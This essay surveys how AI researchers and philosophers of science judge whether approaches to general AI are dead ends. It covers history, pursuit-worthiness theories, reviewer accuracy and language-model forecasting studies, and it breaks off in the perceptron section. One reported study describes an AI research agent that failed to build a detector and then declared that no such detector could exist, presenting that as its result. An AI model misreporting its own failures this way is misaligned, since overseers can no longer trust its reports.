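# How AI research communities try to recognise dead ends on the way to general AI

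## What counts as a dead end, and the two ways to get it wrong

General AI means an AI system with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. Researchers also call it artificial general intelligence (AGI) or human-level AI, and they contrast it with narrow AI, which handles one kind of problem. People have hoped to build it since about the beginning of AI as a field, whose official start the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* entry puts in 1956. Researchers have tried several rival approaches since then. Students choosing thesis topics and agencies setting budgets have had to decide which of them to continue, usually years before the results that would settle the choice. In *A Framework for Searching for General Artificial Intelligence*, Rosa and Feyereisl (2016) treated developing general AI as a search and hoped that shared definitions would narrow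 it. Calling an approach a dead end also narrows the search, but a mistaken verdict may rule out an approach that would have worked.

A research direction is a sustained line of work built on a shared core idea. One chess program is a project, while the broader body of work based on the idea that machines should play by searching through possible moves is a direction. A dead end is a research direction that cannot reach the stated goal however much further effort it gets, unless researchers replace its core idea. Because this definition covers all the work that anyone might still do, no number of failures can prove that a direction is a dead end, though a single success would disprove it. The definition makes an exception for replacing the core idea because a laboratory could otherwise replace the idea that made a direction fail, keep the direction's name, and claim that the critics were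 wrong.

### The main directions and their dates

In symbolic AI, people write down facts and rules in explicit symbols, and a program reasons by manipulating them. Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1988), in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, trace the idea to a philosophical tradition that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI, turned into an empirical claim backed by a research programme. Symbolic AI led the field from the 1950s into the 1980s, but its programs were brittle. *The two dragons of cognition*, a 2026 paper on the history of cognitive science, attributes this to the work of keeping an explicit model of the world up to date, because the program had to recompute the model after every outside change before it could act.

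Dreyfus and Dreyfus describe the opposing intuition as modelling the brain instead of the mind's symbols. A neural network is a system of simple connected units that learns the strengths of its connections from data. Frank Rosenblatt introduced an early version, the perceptron, in 1958, but most researchers had turned away from the approach by the early 1970s. *Connectionism & The Perceptron Controversy*, an unsigned online history, dates a revival to 1986, when researchers showed that networks with several layers could learn useful tasks. It then describes another quiet period before the network AlexNet won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012.

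A large language model (LLM) is a large neural network that developers first train to predict text. They now usually train it further by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs, and give it tools such as a web browser. The network design, the transformer, dates from 2017. OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020 and the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022. Researchers now dispute whether developing LLMs can lead to general AI.

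The wording of that dispute is older than the technology. In October 1994 the Royal Society published the papers of a meeting called "Artificial Intelligence and the Mind: New Breakthroughs or Dead-Ends?", edited by Margaret Boden, Alan Bundy and Roger Needham. The contributions ranged from David Willshaw's survey of non-symbolic approaches to a paper by Dennett, Dretske and colleagues (1994), *The Practical Requirements for Making a Conscious Robot*. Boden, a philosopher of cognitive science, wrote the introduction. Kenaw (2008), in *Hubert L. Dreyfus's Critique of Classical AI and its Rationalist Assumptions*, cites the introduction for the observation that AI researchers had developed a variety of programmes in the 1980s and 1990s, and mentions situated robotics, evolutionary robotics and artificial life as examples. With so many programmes under way, a single verdict on whether AI was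 a dead end would not have been very informative.

Kenaw went further, concluding that symbolic AI's failure to produce a thinking machine had falsified the belief that the human mind works by formal rules. This follows only if the failure was permanent, which a poor record up to 2008 cannot establish by itself.

### Other conditions that look like a dead end

A stalled direction is one that has stopped progressing, for reasons that may or may not be permanent. Symbolic AI in the 1980s is a good example, because the people closest to it disagreed about what the stall meant. Geffner (2018), in *Model-free, Model-based, and General Intelligence*, recounts that the programs tended to fail on cases their programmers had not anticipated, and that it was natural to blame missing knowledge. Some researchers kept the method but gave up breadth, narrowing the subject matter until they could write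 down everything relevant. This produced expert systems, programs that apply specialists' rules in one domain. Others, in the Cyc project, set out to write down all of common sense, betting that the core idea was sound and only lacked knowledge. Much of the field moved away from ill-defined problems altogether and designed algorithms for well-defined mathematical tasks. The stall was compatible with both the Cyc builders' view and that of the expert-system builders.

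Some directions stall because the hardware or data they need is not yet available. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, won by brute-force search, and according to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *The relationship between matter and life*, the essential ideas were already in place in a much earlier program by Richard Greenblatt. Brooks adds that computing got about a thousand times cheaper between 1975 and the early 1990s, but the gains went into giving each person their own machine, so the power available to an individual scientist hardly changed. Flat results over that period are therefore weak evidence against a method that needs a lot of computation, since few researchers had run it with much more than before. Neural networks had a similar problem in the 1990s and 2000s. According to the unsigned history cited above, they did worse than kernel methods,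 a rival statistical technique, on most benchmarks while large image collections and fast graphics chips were still missing. Someone comparing scores in 2000 would have had a reasonable case for dropping neural networks.

Defenders of a real dead end can also claim indefinitely that it needs more computing power. Researchers can test that claim only if the defenders specify in advance how much more it needs and what should improve as a result.

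A direction can also be useful, even very profitable, without leading to general AI. Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, observed in *Logical vs. Analogical* that programs designed from the top down had found many successful applications in technical, specialised areas. Such success is little evidence that an approach can work across many areas. It can even delay the recognition of a dead end, because customers and prizes keep arriving after progress towards general AI has stopped.

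### Relative to which goal, and under which description

Search was not a dead end for chess, but whether it was one for general AI depends on how one defines general AI. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has described it as a system able to do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) require the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, which they measure from 0% to 100% with the kinds of tests psychologists give people. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmarks, looks instead at how efficiently a system learns new skills.

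A direction could reach one of these goals and be a dead end for another. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) used five families of definition to assess the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, only the definitions based on task performance supported the claim. Those based on levels of capability, psychological testing and skill acquisition did not, and the claim could not be judged under the economic definitions without data on how far AI replaces labour. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and did the scoring alone, and AI systems have advanced since, but the definitions measure different quantities whatever the scores.

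Google DeepMind researchers have defined AGI by broad generality combined with performance at or above human level. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects that definition, arguing that no system with finite resources could meet it. If the objection is right, every direction is a dead end relative to that goal, and calling a direction a dead end cannot help anyone choose between them.

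How the direction is described matters just as much. When Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons* in 1969, readers took it as proof that neural networks were finished. Papert later wrote in *One AI or Many?* (1988) that the book had demonstrated serious limitations only in one-layer networks, and had misleadingly suggested that these were the heart of the whole approach. So single-layer networks could be a dead end even if neural networks in general were not. When neural networks revived in the 1980s, supporters used the label "connectionism" for a family of research strategies with subfamilies. The philosopher Daniel Dennett remarked in *Mother Nature versus the Walking Encyclopedia* (1989) that opponents were keen to wipe it out "in one fell swoop".

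If a broad family of methods cannot reach the goal, then no member of it can. But one member's failure does not show that the others will fail, and one member's success shows that the family is not a dead end. Critics are therefore tempted to prove something about a narrow class of methods and claim it about a broad one. Defenders are tempted to describe their direction so broadly ("learning from data", say) that no failure could count against it. The current argument over language models has both problems, since "predicting text" and "an LLM with reinforcement learning and tools" are different targets, and a verdict on one may not apply to the other. Nobody can check a claim that a direction is a dead end until its author states the goal and the direction's core idea.

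### False abandonment and late abandonment

Even when both are stated, a community can make two mistakes. It can drop a direction that would have succeeded (false abandonment), or continue one long after the evidence against it was available (late abandonment).

Suppose a community works on 100 directions, of which 20 would eventually succeed and 80 are dead ends. At year five, 10 of the 20 and 72 of the 80 have stalled. By year fifteen the 10 have recovered and the 72 have not. If the community drops everything that has stalled at year five, it loses 10 directions that would have worked. If it waits until year fifteen, it loses none of them but spends another ten years on each of 72 dead ends, or 720 direction-years. Choosing a deadline in between trades one error against the other, because the two kinds of stalled direction look the same at year five and any extra time goes to both. Only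 better evidence that distinguishes the two kinds can reduce both errors together.

How patient to be depends on the stakes. Let p be the probability that a stalled direction would succeed if researchers continued, V the net value of that success, and W the cost of the further work if it fails. On average, dropping the direction loses p × V and continuing wastes (1 − p) × W, so continuing is better when V/W is greater than (1 − p)/p. In the example, p is 10/82, or about 12%, so ten more years are worth funding if a success is worth more than 7.2 times what those years cost. A researcher can therefore consistently believe that a direction is probably a dead end and that somebody should keep working on it. For this reason, philosophers of science separate pursuit-worthiness (whether an idea deserves further work now) from whether the idea is true or proven.

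In practice nobody knows these quantities, and history is a biased guide to them. Late abandonment leaves a record of budgets and disappointing papers, but false abandonment becomes visible only if someone later revives the direction and it works. Neural networks are the familiar example because a few researchers kept working on them. If everyone had stopped, dropping them might still look sensible. There have probably been more false abandonments than are known, but it is hard to say how many more.

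Researchers can't rerun the history of a field with more patience, but they can do something similar with AI agents, programs based on LLMs that carry out research projects on their own. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, gave teams of six agents the research questions of three published papers, withheld the findings, and counted how many the agents rediscovered. Each agent had to propose a direction to a supervising agent and stick to it for a fixed period, and could switch only in exceptional cases. It also had to reassess its work every 50 rounds. On a question about whether a game-playing network forms internal plans, the teams rediscovered 75.8% of the findings. When Du and Chung removed both requirements, that share fell to 57.9% and the average project shortened from 67.0 rounds to 55.5. The agents kept making easy early measurements and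 built less on what they had already found.

This comparison does not show that persistence is better in general. It covers three runs of each version on one question. Du and Chung also removed the two requirements together, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of sticking to a direction from the effect of reassessing it. The question came from a published paper, so it was known to have an answer, which favours patience. The requirements did not give the agents good taste either. One of the original paper's authors rated 24 of the agents' proposals that went beyond the paper's findings, and gave three quarters of them 1 or 2 points out of 5.

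*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes two clear examples of late abandonment. In both case studies, the agent repeatedly reviewed its own work and reached negative verdicts, but never dropped its approach and started again. Both agents could have handed the problem to a fresh subagent that knew nothing of the failed attempts, but they rarely did. One agent was trying to build a detector for a project on TabPFN, a neural network for tabular data. After its early attempts failed, it argued that no such detector could exist and wrote that up as its result. The experimenters had required a paper and offered no way to abstain, which may explain the choice. Even so, the agent generalised from its own failed attempts to every possible detector, when it could have spent the remaining time and budget on a different approach.

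## Judging promise before there are results

The agent that failed to build a detector did not distinguish whether a working detector was likely to exist from whether the search for one deserved more of the budget. The philosopher Larry Laudan separated these two kinds of question in *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), and *The Pursuitworthiness of Experiments* (Fischer, 2025) traces the idea of pursuit-worthiness back to that book.

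For Laudan, scientists accept a theory when they treat it as if it were true, for example when they rely on it to decide that a drug is safe enough to give to volunteers. They pursue a theory when they decide to work on it. Laudan noticed that scientists often pursue theories that are much less believable than their rivals, and thought this could be rational. A new theory has had no time to gather support, and it will never gather any if everyone works on the theory that already has the most.

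Duerr and Fischer (2025), in *Rationally warranted promise*, point out that an analogy or a rule of thumb is a poor reason to believe a theory but can be a reasonable basis for working on it, often because no evidence exists yet. But if any hunch were reason enough to work on a theory, nobody could ever be wrong to continue. Philosophers have therefore spent about fifty years looking for signs that separate promising ideas from the rest.

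### Progress so far as a sign of promise

Imre Lakatos proposed the best-known test around 1970. *Methodology of scientific research programmes* divides a research programme into a "hard core" of fixed assumptions and a "protective belt" of other assumptions that researchers change when a prediction fails. The hard core corresponds closely to the core idea of a research direction. A programme is progressive while changes to its belt lead to new predictions, some of which turn out to be right. It is degenerating when the changes only explain away past failures. A progressive rival supersedes a degenerating programme if it can also explain that programme's successes.

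The Cyc project shows how Lakatos's test would work in AI. Its builders blamed the project's shortcomings on missing knowledge, which changed the protective belt but left the core idea alone. This change would count as progress if the builders had used it to predict that some new ability would appear at a stated amount of knowledge, and it had then appeared. If they answered each disappointment by asking for more knowledge, the programme was degenerating.

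Applying the test requires agreement on what the core is, which researchers working in the same direction may not have. Alan Musgrave argued in 1976 that even Newton's followers had not all decided to treat the core of Newtonian mechanics as beyond refutation, contrary to what Lakatos supposed.

Laudan's own test was simpler. He judged whether to accept a theory by how many problems it had solved, weighted by their importance, and whether to pursue it by how fast it was solving them. Suppose an established tradition has solved 200 problems and solves 2 more a year, while a newcomer has solved 20 and solves 10 more a year. At these rates, the newcomer needs more than 22 years to catch up. Laudan would accept the established tradition today but still consider it rational to work on the newcomer.

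This rule seems right for a new tradition that is progressing steadily, but a rate of progress is hard to measure and easy to misread. Researchers have to decide what counts as one problem. They also tend to solve the easy problems first, which makes any young direction look better than it is. von Eckardt (1990), in *Some Remarks on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Rationality*, criticised the rule with particular attention to cognitive science, where people were then arguing about whether the field was worth pursuing. Neural networks would probably have done badly by this rule around 2000, when kernel methods were ahead on most benchmarks. Strictly, Laudan's rule says only that it is rational to pursue the fastest tradition, not that it is irrational to pursue a slower one, so it doesn't give researchers a reason to abandon slower traditions.

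### Feyerabend's objection and Lakatos's reply

In *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (1970), Paul Feyerabend defended the "principle of tenacity", his term for choosing the theory that promises the most fruitful results and sticking to it even if it runs into considerable difficulties. He argued that theories can improve and may come to explain facts that seemed to refute them. Experiments can also be wrong. When D. C. Miller repeated the Michelson–Morley experiment, a test for the Earth's motion through the ether, physicists took about 25 years to account for the disturbances in his results.

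Feyerabend's most important reason was that a test of a theory always relies on other sciences, which may lag behind. Testing Copernicus's astronomy with a telescope required assumptions about the atmosphere, motion and how people see through lenses, and nobody could expect all of those subjects to improve as soon as someone proposed that the Earth moves. A good theory can therefore conflict with the evidence only because it came early. Neural networks in the 1990s fit this description well, because a good test of them depended on progress in graphics chips and image collections.

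The same patience is a problem for Lakatos. A research programme that looks degenerating may be about to recover, so the label by itself gives nobody a reason to leave. Feyerabend objected that if Lakatos added a time limit, a defender could always ask why it should not be a little longer, and the test would provide no basis for an answer.

Lakatos replied that he was offering a way of keeping score, not ordering anyone to stop. In his view, scientists may stay with a degenerating programme, even after a rival has overtaken it, as long as they admit how poor its record is. Journal editors may still reject their papers, and foundations may deny them funding.

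This is a fair answer for individual scientists, who can risk their own time. But editors and funders still have to decide when to stop, and they can't predict the future any better than the scientists can. Feyerabend was right that no deadline follows from a pattern of successes and failures alone. A deadline has to be based on what would be lost by waiting longer and what a recovery would be worth, and Lakatos's test includes neither.

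### Signs of promise other than a track record

Other philosophers have looked for promise in the idea itself. Whitt (1992), in *Indices of Theory Promise*, observed that scientists often appeal to a theory's promise when deciding what to pursue, but that philosophers had said little about how to assess it. Fischer describes two of Whitt's indices. One is a useful analogy, which directs researchers towards particular problems they might solve. The other is a set of experimental strategies for attacking those problems.

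Symbolic AI and neural networks, the old rivals in AI, both do well by Whitt's indices. Symbolic AI had the analogy of the running program and neural networks had that of the brain, and each analogy suggested years of experiments. A funder could use the indices to weed out proposals that suggest no further research, but it is hard to see how anyone could have used them to choose between these two directions.

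Thomas Nickles calls this kind of judgement heuristic appraisal, an assessment of how much an idea is likely to help future research. *What Should We Do in Science?*, an essay on pursuit-worthiness, quotes his view that a decision about what to work on next depends less on an idea's "confirmation track record" than on its promise for future innovation. The essay adds that a science which only continues its existing programmes will have no alternatives ready when its best theory runs into trouble. These are good reasons not to rely on the record alone, but promise is easy to claim and harder to check than a record. A neural-network researcher in 2000 could have made a strong case on Nickles's grounds, but so, probably, could the supporters of many approaches that are now forgotten.

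The list of proposed criteria has grown to include conceptual clarity, explanatory power, potential coherence and the ability to unify separate results. Some philosophers have begun to doubt that any such criterion holds across all of science. One recent argument, inspired by Feyerabend, challenges even minimal criteria, while granting that criteria may make research more efficient in particular contexts. Virmajoki (2023), in *Pursuitworthiness in the Scheme of Futures*, argues that each criterion suits some possible futures of science and leaves out others, so its merits depend on which futures one considers. For example, ranking directions by their current rate of progress leaves out the future in which the hardware a slow direction needs becomes cheap.

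Two recent proposals avoid giving each idea a fixed score. *Sins of inquiry* (2022) starts from criticism instead of promise. It treats a pursuit as a practice with norms for asking and answering questions, so a critic has to show which norm the researchers have broken. Penn and Bauer (2025), in *Judging the Worth of Pursuing*, would judge a project by how it responds to new results. They contrast Ptolemaic astronomy, which put the Earth at the centre but responded to observations, with modern pseudoscientific versions of the same belief. They want funders to adjust support as a project proceeds instead of deciding once. Their proposal is close to Lakatos's idea, with more frequent scoring. It would identify a direction whose researchers had stopped responding to evidence, but a direction can respond to every result and still be a dead end, as Ptolemaic astronomy was.

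### What a cheap trial is worth

Economic accounts of pursuit-worthiness consider the resources a project needs, which Lakatos left out. They go back to the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who complained that hypotheses arrive in "an overwhelming flood" while testing each one takes time, energy and money. In Fischer's version, a decision about an experiment depends on what scientists could learn from it, how likely they are to learn it, and how much effort it takes. A project is better than another if it has a larger expected gain for the same effort, or takes less effort for the same expected gain.

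Most real choices are between options that differ in both respects, and Fischer admits that there is very little general guidance for comparing one gain in knowledge with another. Duerr and Fischer therefore leave the comparison to competent scientists, who judge which theoretical virtues, such as explanatory power or agreement with evidence, an idea can reasonably be expected to achieve. They do not expect a numerical result, but even made-up numbers are useful for seeing what a trial adds.

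Suppose a research direction costs 10 to fund in full and has a 0.08 probability of success, which would pay 100. Funding it outright returns 8 on average, for an average loss of 2. Now suppose the funder can first run a small trial that costs 1, and pays for the full programme only if the direction passes. Sound directions pass with probability 0.8 and unsound ones with probability 0.2.

Of 1,000 directions like this one, 80 would be sound and 920 unsound. Trials would cost 1,000 in total, and 64 of the sound directions and 184 of the unsound ones would pass. Funding these 248 would cost 2,480, and the 64 successes would return 6,400. The net gain would be 6,400 − 2,480 − 1,000 = 2,920, or about 2.9 per direction, whereas funding everything without trials would lose 2 per direction.

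Nearly three quarters of the directions that pass the trial are dead ends, and 16 sound ones fail it and go unfunded (false abandonment). The trial is useful despite these errors because it costs little compared with the full programme and because a failure stops the spending. With these pass rates, it would still break even at a price of 3.9.

Running a trial first also makes the experts' disagreements matter less. Funding the direction outright breaks even at a probability of 10%, so an expert who estimates 8% and one who estimates 12% will disagree about whether to go ahead. But both should want the trial first, because it is the best choice for any estimate between about 4% and 27%. The experts only need to agree that the probability is in that range.

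A free opinion can replace the trial only if it is accurate enough. If the funder follows an adviser who is equally good at recognising sound and unsound directions, the advice is worth nothing unless the adviser is right more than 56% of the time. At 60% it brings in 0.64 per direction, and at 80% it is as useful as the trial and costs nothing. The adviser's confidence does not affect these figures, so someone who is certain but right only half the time adds nothing.

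The result depends on the pass rates, which nobody knows in advance. If sound directions needed hardware that did not exist yet, many of them would fail a small trial. Once their pass rate fell below about 0.4, the trial would no longer be worth running. A pass can also mislead. An early success need not be a step towards the final goal (the first-step fallacy), and a method that works at small scale may not improve with size. Researchers draw scaling curves to check whether it does.

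Some trials are useful whatever the result. Duerr and Fischer give the example of the search for the Higgs boson at the Large Hadron Collider, where physicists expected to learn a great deal whether they found the particle or ruled it out. Fischer adds that an experimental facility may be worth building because it serves several research questions at once. In AI, this favours trials that inform more than one line of research, such as a shared test of rival methods.

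### How well reviewers judge proposals and papers

Nobody has tracked the accuracy of forecasts about whole research directions over decades. The evidence on whether experts exceed a threshold like 56% therefore concerns grants, papers and single ideas.

Some of the evidence on reviewers' judgement is encouraging. *Big Names or Big Ideas* (Li and Agha, 2015) compared reviewers' scores with later output for more than 130,000 grants that the US National Institutes of Health funded between 1980 and 2008. A score one standard deviation worse went with 7% fewer publications, 15% fewer citations and 14% fewer follow-on patents. The link held after controlling for applicants' earlier publications and grants, so the reviewers were doing more than recognising famous names. But the study covers only funded proposals. Nobody knows what the rejected ones would have produced, so the study can't show how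 often reviewers' decisions led to false abandonment.

For *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues ran a real grant competition at a research university and randomly assigned reviewers to proposals, producing 2,130 reviewer-proposal pairs. Reviewers gave lower scores to highly novel proposals and to proposals close to their own expertise. The study didn't measure how the proposals turned out, so some of the low scores may have been deserved. But a new research direction starts out as a highly novel proposal, so if reviewers penalise novelty itself, they will reject some good directions at the proposal stage.

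Reviewers also often disagree with one another. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) describes how the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, sent 170 of 1,678 submissions to two separate committees in 2014. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (2023) reports that the committees reached different decisions on 43 of 166 papers, or 25.9%. Two committees deciding at random would have disagreed on 37.5%. When the organisers repeated the experiment in 2021, the committees disagreed on 23.0%, compared with about 35% for random decisions.

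The committees in 2021 disagreed on 23% of the papers but accepted only 22.7%, so each would have rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Seven years after the first experiment, its organisers found that review scores had no correlation with later citations among the accepted papers of 2014, although they had some among the rejected papers. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* concludes that the reviewers could identify poor papers well but struggled to identify good ones, even with finished papers and their results in front of them.

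### Predicting which of two ideas will work

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) asked forecasters which of two competing ideas from AI conference papers had won on more of the benchmarks. A pair might be two methods for getting round a chatbot's safety training. The forecasters read descriptions that left out how well each idea had done. For 45 pairs about language technology, the team recruited 25 researchers, five for each of five topics. The researchers spent about nine minutes on each answer, and most had published on the topic they judged.

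The majority vote of the five experts was right on 48.9% of the pairs, no better than tossing a coin. Taking only the best expert on each topic raised the figure to 60.0%, but Wen and colleagues picked the best experts by their scores on these same pairs, so some of them were probably just lucky.

The experts agreed with their group's majority 75.1% of the time, which Wen and colleagues compare with the agreement between conference reviewers. However, each expert's own vote counts towards the majority, so even five people tossing coins would agree with their own majority about 69% of the time. The experts therefore shared very little judgement, and it is not surprising that combining their votes did not help. They also often chose the more mathematical of two ideas when it was the worse one.

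A language model did better after further training. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs with known winners and gave it a tool for looking up older papers. It got 64.4% of the experts' 45 pairs right and 77% of all 1,585 test pairs. Each test pair included at least one idea that appeared after the model's original training data ended. On 33 pairs built from unpublished ideas, it scored 63.6%.

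The lead over the experts is seven pairs out of 45, so its size is quite uncertain. The result on the full test set is much firmer. Models without the special training scored around 50%, which Wen and colleagues describe as no better than guessing. That description is slightly harsh, because each model had to judge every pair twice, once with the ideas in each order, and inconsistent answers counted as wrong. Independent guesses would have scored 25% under this rule. The rule did not apply to the experts.

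A follow-up suggests that training matters more than model size. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, gathered 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards. A small model with 8 billion parameters reached 77.1% after fine-tuning on past outcomes, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5, which is much more capable but did not have that training. When they trained the small model to explain its choices as well, it scored 71.35%. A plausible reading is that researchers lack practice with feedback, because they read many papers but rarely write down a forecast and score it.

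Pairs of published ideas leave out the common case of an idea that looks good as a proposal but does not work when tried. Si, Hashimoto and Yang studied this case in *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025). They started with ideas for new ways of prompting language models, which reviewers had already scored as proposals. Some ideas came from human experts and others from an AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. Si and colleagues randomly assigned 43 of the ideas to 43 researchers, who each spent an average of 103 hours carrying out the idea and writing a short paper. Reviewers who did not know where the ideas came from then scored the finished projects.

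On a scale from 1 to 10, the effectiveness score of the AI agent's ideas fell from 6.0 to 4.1 after they were carried out, while that of the human ideas stayed at 4.8. The AI ideas had clearly scored higher as proposals but ended slightly behind, though with 43 projects the final difference could be chance. The correlations between scores before and after the work matter more for judging promise. For overall scores, the correlation was only 0.16 among the human ideas and −0.09 among the AI ideas. For excitement, it was −0.32 among the AI ideas, so the more exciting proposals tended to become less exciting projects. With 19 human and 24 AI ideas, correlations weaker than roughly 0.4 could be chance. The study therefore found no sign that reviewers can foresee which ideas will succeed, but it cannot rule out modest foresight.

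The reviewers' comments help to explain why. Many had assumed the method would work when they scored the proposals. One wrote that the outcome was "pretty hard to predict" and that everything depended on the experiments. Once results existed, reviewers also noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs, which they had hardly mentioned before. A high score for a proposal often reflected how good the idea would be if it worked (the 100 in the worked example) and left out the chance that it would work (the 0.08).

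### Forecasts by the models of 2026

Comparisons between people and models go out of date quickly. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) gave people and GPT-4o the same evidence about 100 advances in AI research. The people forecast the advances better, scoring 0.65 on timing against GPT-4o's 0.54. But GPT-4o came out in 2024, and current models are far stronger.

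Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) tested five recent language models in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* Language models proposed changes to working solutions for eight machine-learning competitions, with half the changes meant to improve the score and half to worsen it. The researchers ran every change and kept 269 for analysis. Each of the five models had to predict the new score from the task, the existing code and the proposed change.

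The best of them, Claude Opus 5.5, predicted the right direction for 82% of the changes, and its predictions explained about half of the variation in their size (R² = 0.49). Bansal and colleagues estimate that running only the idea it ranked highest out of many would achieve about 70% of the best idea's improvement over the average idea. For the weakest model, Kimi K3, they estimate 36%. Accuracy also varied a lot by task, with Opus 5.5's predictions explaining 94% of the variation on a task about toxic comments and 39% on one about dog breeds.

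All five models underestimated the largest changes. Where a change improved the score by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 predicted about 1.2 on average. Any forecaster with incomplete information will show this pattern, because the largest results are partly luck, though Bansal and colleagues call it systematic underestimation. Their figures imply that when Opus 5.5 predicted an improvement of one standard deviation, the actual improvement averaged about 0.8, so telling the model to predict larger changes would make its forecasts worse. The pattern still limits how useful the forecasts are for choosing research directions, because an idea that will produce exceptional results will usually look only fairly good beforehand.

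*Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) found that giving a model knowledge from past experiments can improve its ranking of new ones more than switching to another model or letting it reason for longer. The study used over 2,600 experimental records from nine research settings, which had taken more than 171,000 hours on H100 processors to produce. Knowledge from past experiments in a setting raised the rank correlation between models' predictions and the results of new experiments by 0.27. When an automated research system used these predictions to choose what to run, its best gain rose by 15.8% with knowledge from the same setting and by 11.6% with knowledge from other settings. This fits the calculation above, because a small test can improve later judgements as well as the one decision it was run to inform.

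Models do best when they can learn from results as they go. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave people and models eight research problems and up to 40 hours on one H100 processor. To keep programming skill out of the comparison, each person or model described experiments in words, and a separate AI agent wrote the code and reported the outcome. The study recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem, and compared models with the best human attempt. That attempt used 2.3 times as much computing as Opus 5.5 needed to reach the same score (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), and Opus 5.5 did it at about a thirtieth of the cost. The computing ratio for the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

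AI systems are now better than good human researchers at choosing the next experiment on problems like the ones Jaffe and Sherburn chose, which had quick feedback and a numerical score. Deciding which problem to work on, or when to give up on a whole approach, is a different skill.

*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) came closer to that by letting the models choose what to test. Six models read seven recent papers on language technology, proposed five small experiments at a time, forecast whether each would pass a threshold they had set, and ranked the five by how much they were worth pursuing. Other AI agents then attempted all 415 experiments, including the lowest-ranked ones, and three models judged their value. The study had no human comparison, and two of the three judges were also being tested.

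The forecasts were better than using the average pass rate, but a fresh copy of the same model, which had seen only the paper and the written proposals, did about as well. The proposers had also read the code and searched the literature, and this did not measurably improve their forecasts. Their first choice was the judges' favourite in 38% of cases, compared with 20% for a random pick. But Kanke could not show that their choices were better than picking the experiment the model had written down first.

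Half of the sound experiments that missed their success threshold still gave informative evidence, mostly against the hypothesis. The threshold could also be misleading. Four groups of agents tested the same claim about one paper, and the reviewing models judged that all four results supported it. Three of the experiments passed with a threshold of 5 percentage points, but the fourth failed because its designer had set the threshold at 8.

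The models tended to write down the obvious experiments first and then rank them highly. When Kanke asked fresh copies to rank the proposals, their top choice was less likely than a random pick to be a non-obvious experiment that went beyond the paper. A laboratory that let these judges choose its experiments would therefore try fewer unexpected ideas than one that chose at random.

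## Arguments that an approach cannot work

Forecasts and small trials can only make a direction look more or less likely to succeed. Some critics have tried to do better, by arguing that a direction is bound to fail whatever anyone tries. If they are right, nobody needs to pay for the trial. Their arguments usually have the following form, which critics of language models also use today:

- Systems of type X cannot do Y.
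- General AI requires Y.
- Therefore X is a dead end.

The usual weakness in an argument that an approach cannot work is how it describes the approach. Once a critic has shown that one type of system cannot do a task, researchers can add a part or change a rule to build a similar system that the argument does not cover. To rule out the whole direction, the critic would have to show that every version of its core idea shares some feature that prevents it from doing the task. The two best-known attempts to do this in AI date from the 1960s. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved theorems about perceptrons, and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked symbolic AI.

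### The exclusive-or problem

Frank Rosenblatt's first large perceptron, the Mark 1, learned to sort simple images. According to *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991), it had 400 input units arranged in a square "retina", 512 association units that each received signals from up to 40 inputs, and 8 output units. Training changed only the connections from the association units to the output units, so researchers now call it a single-layer perceptron. An output unit multiplies each incoming signal by the strength of its connection (the weight), adds the results, and switches on if the total exceeds a threshold.

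Rosenblatt showed that if some set of weights gives the right answers, his training rule will find a suitable set after a finite number of corrections. But for some tasks no such weights exist. The standard example is exclusive-or, where the output should be on when exactly one of two inputs is on. Suppose the two inputs connect directly to one output unit, with weights w₁ and w₂ and threshold t. The four possible inputs then require:

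- both inputs off, output off: 0 ≤ t
- only the first input on, output on: w₁ > t
- only the second input on, output on: w₂ > t
- both inputs on, output off: w₁ + w₂ ≤ t

Adding the two middle inequalities gives w₁ + w₂ > 2t. Since t is at least 0, 2t is at least t, so w₁ + w₂ > t, which contradicts the last line. No weights can satisfy all four conditions, so more training or a faster computer will not help.

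One extra unit solves the problem. Researchers now call it a hidden unit because it is neither an input nor an output. It switches on only when both inputs are on, and it connects to the output with a weight of −2. The two inputs each connect to the output with a weight of 1, and the output has a threshold of 0.5. One input alone produces a total of 1, which turns the output on, while both together produce 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, which leaves it off. The new network still consists of simple units with adjustable connections, so it keeps the core idea of neural networks.

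Researchers knew about the limits of single-layer networks well before Minsky and Papert's book. Olazaran cites a 1961 review in which J. K. Hawkins used exclusive-or to illustrate them. Hawkins added that networks with several layers could compute any logical function, but that nobody had found a general way to train the intermediate layers.

### What Minsky and Papert proved and what they guessed

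A machine like the Mark 1 can solve the exclusive-or problem, which popular accounts often say put an end to the perceptron, because an association unit that receives both inputs can act as the hidden unit. In *Perceptrons* (1969), Minsky and Papert therefore asked the harder question of how much of the image a single association unit has to receive. They thought that this kind of parallel machine was only interesting if each association unit did something simple with local information. They defined the order of a perceptron as the largest number of inputs that any of its association units receives.

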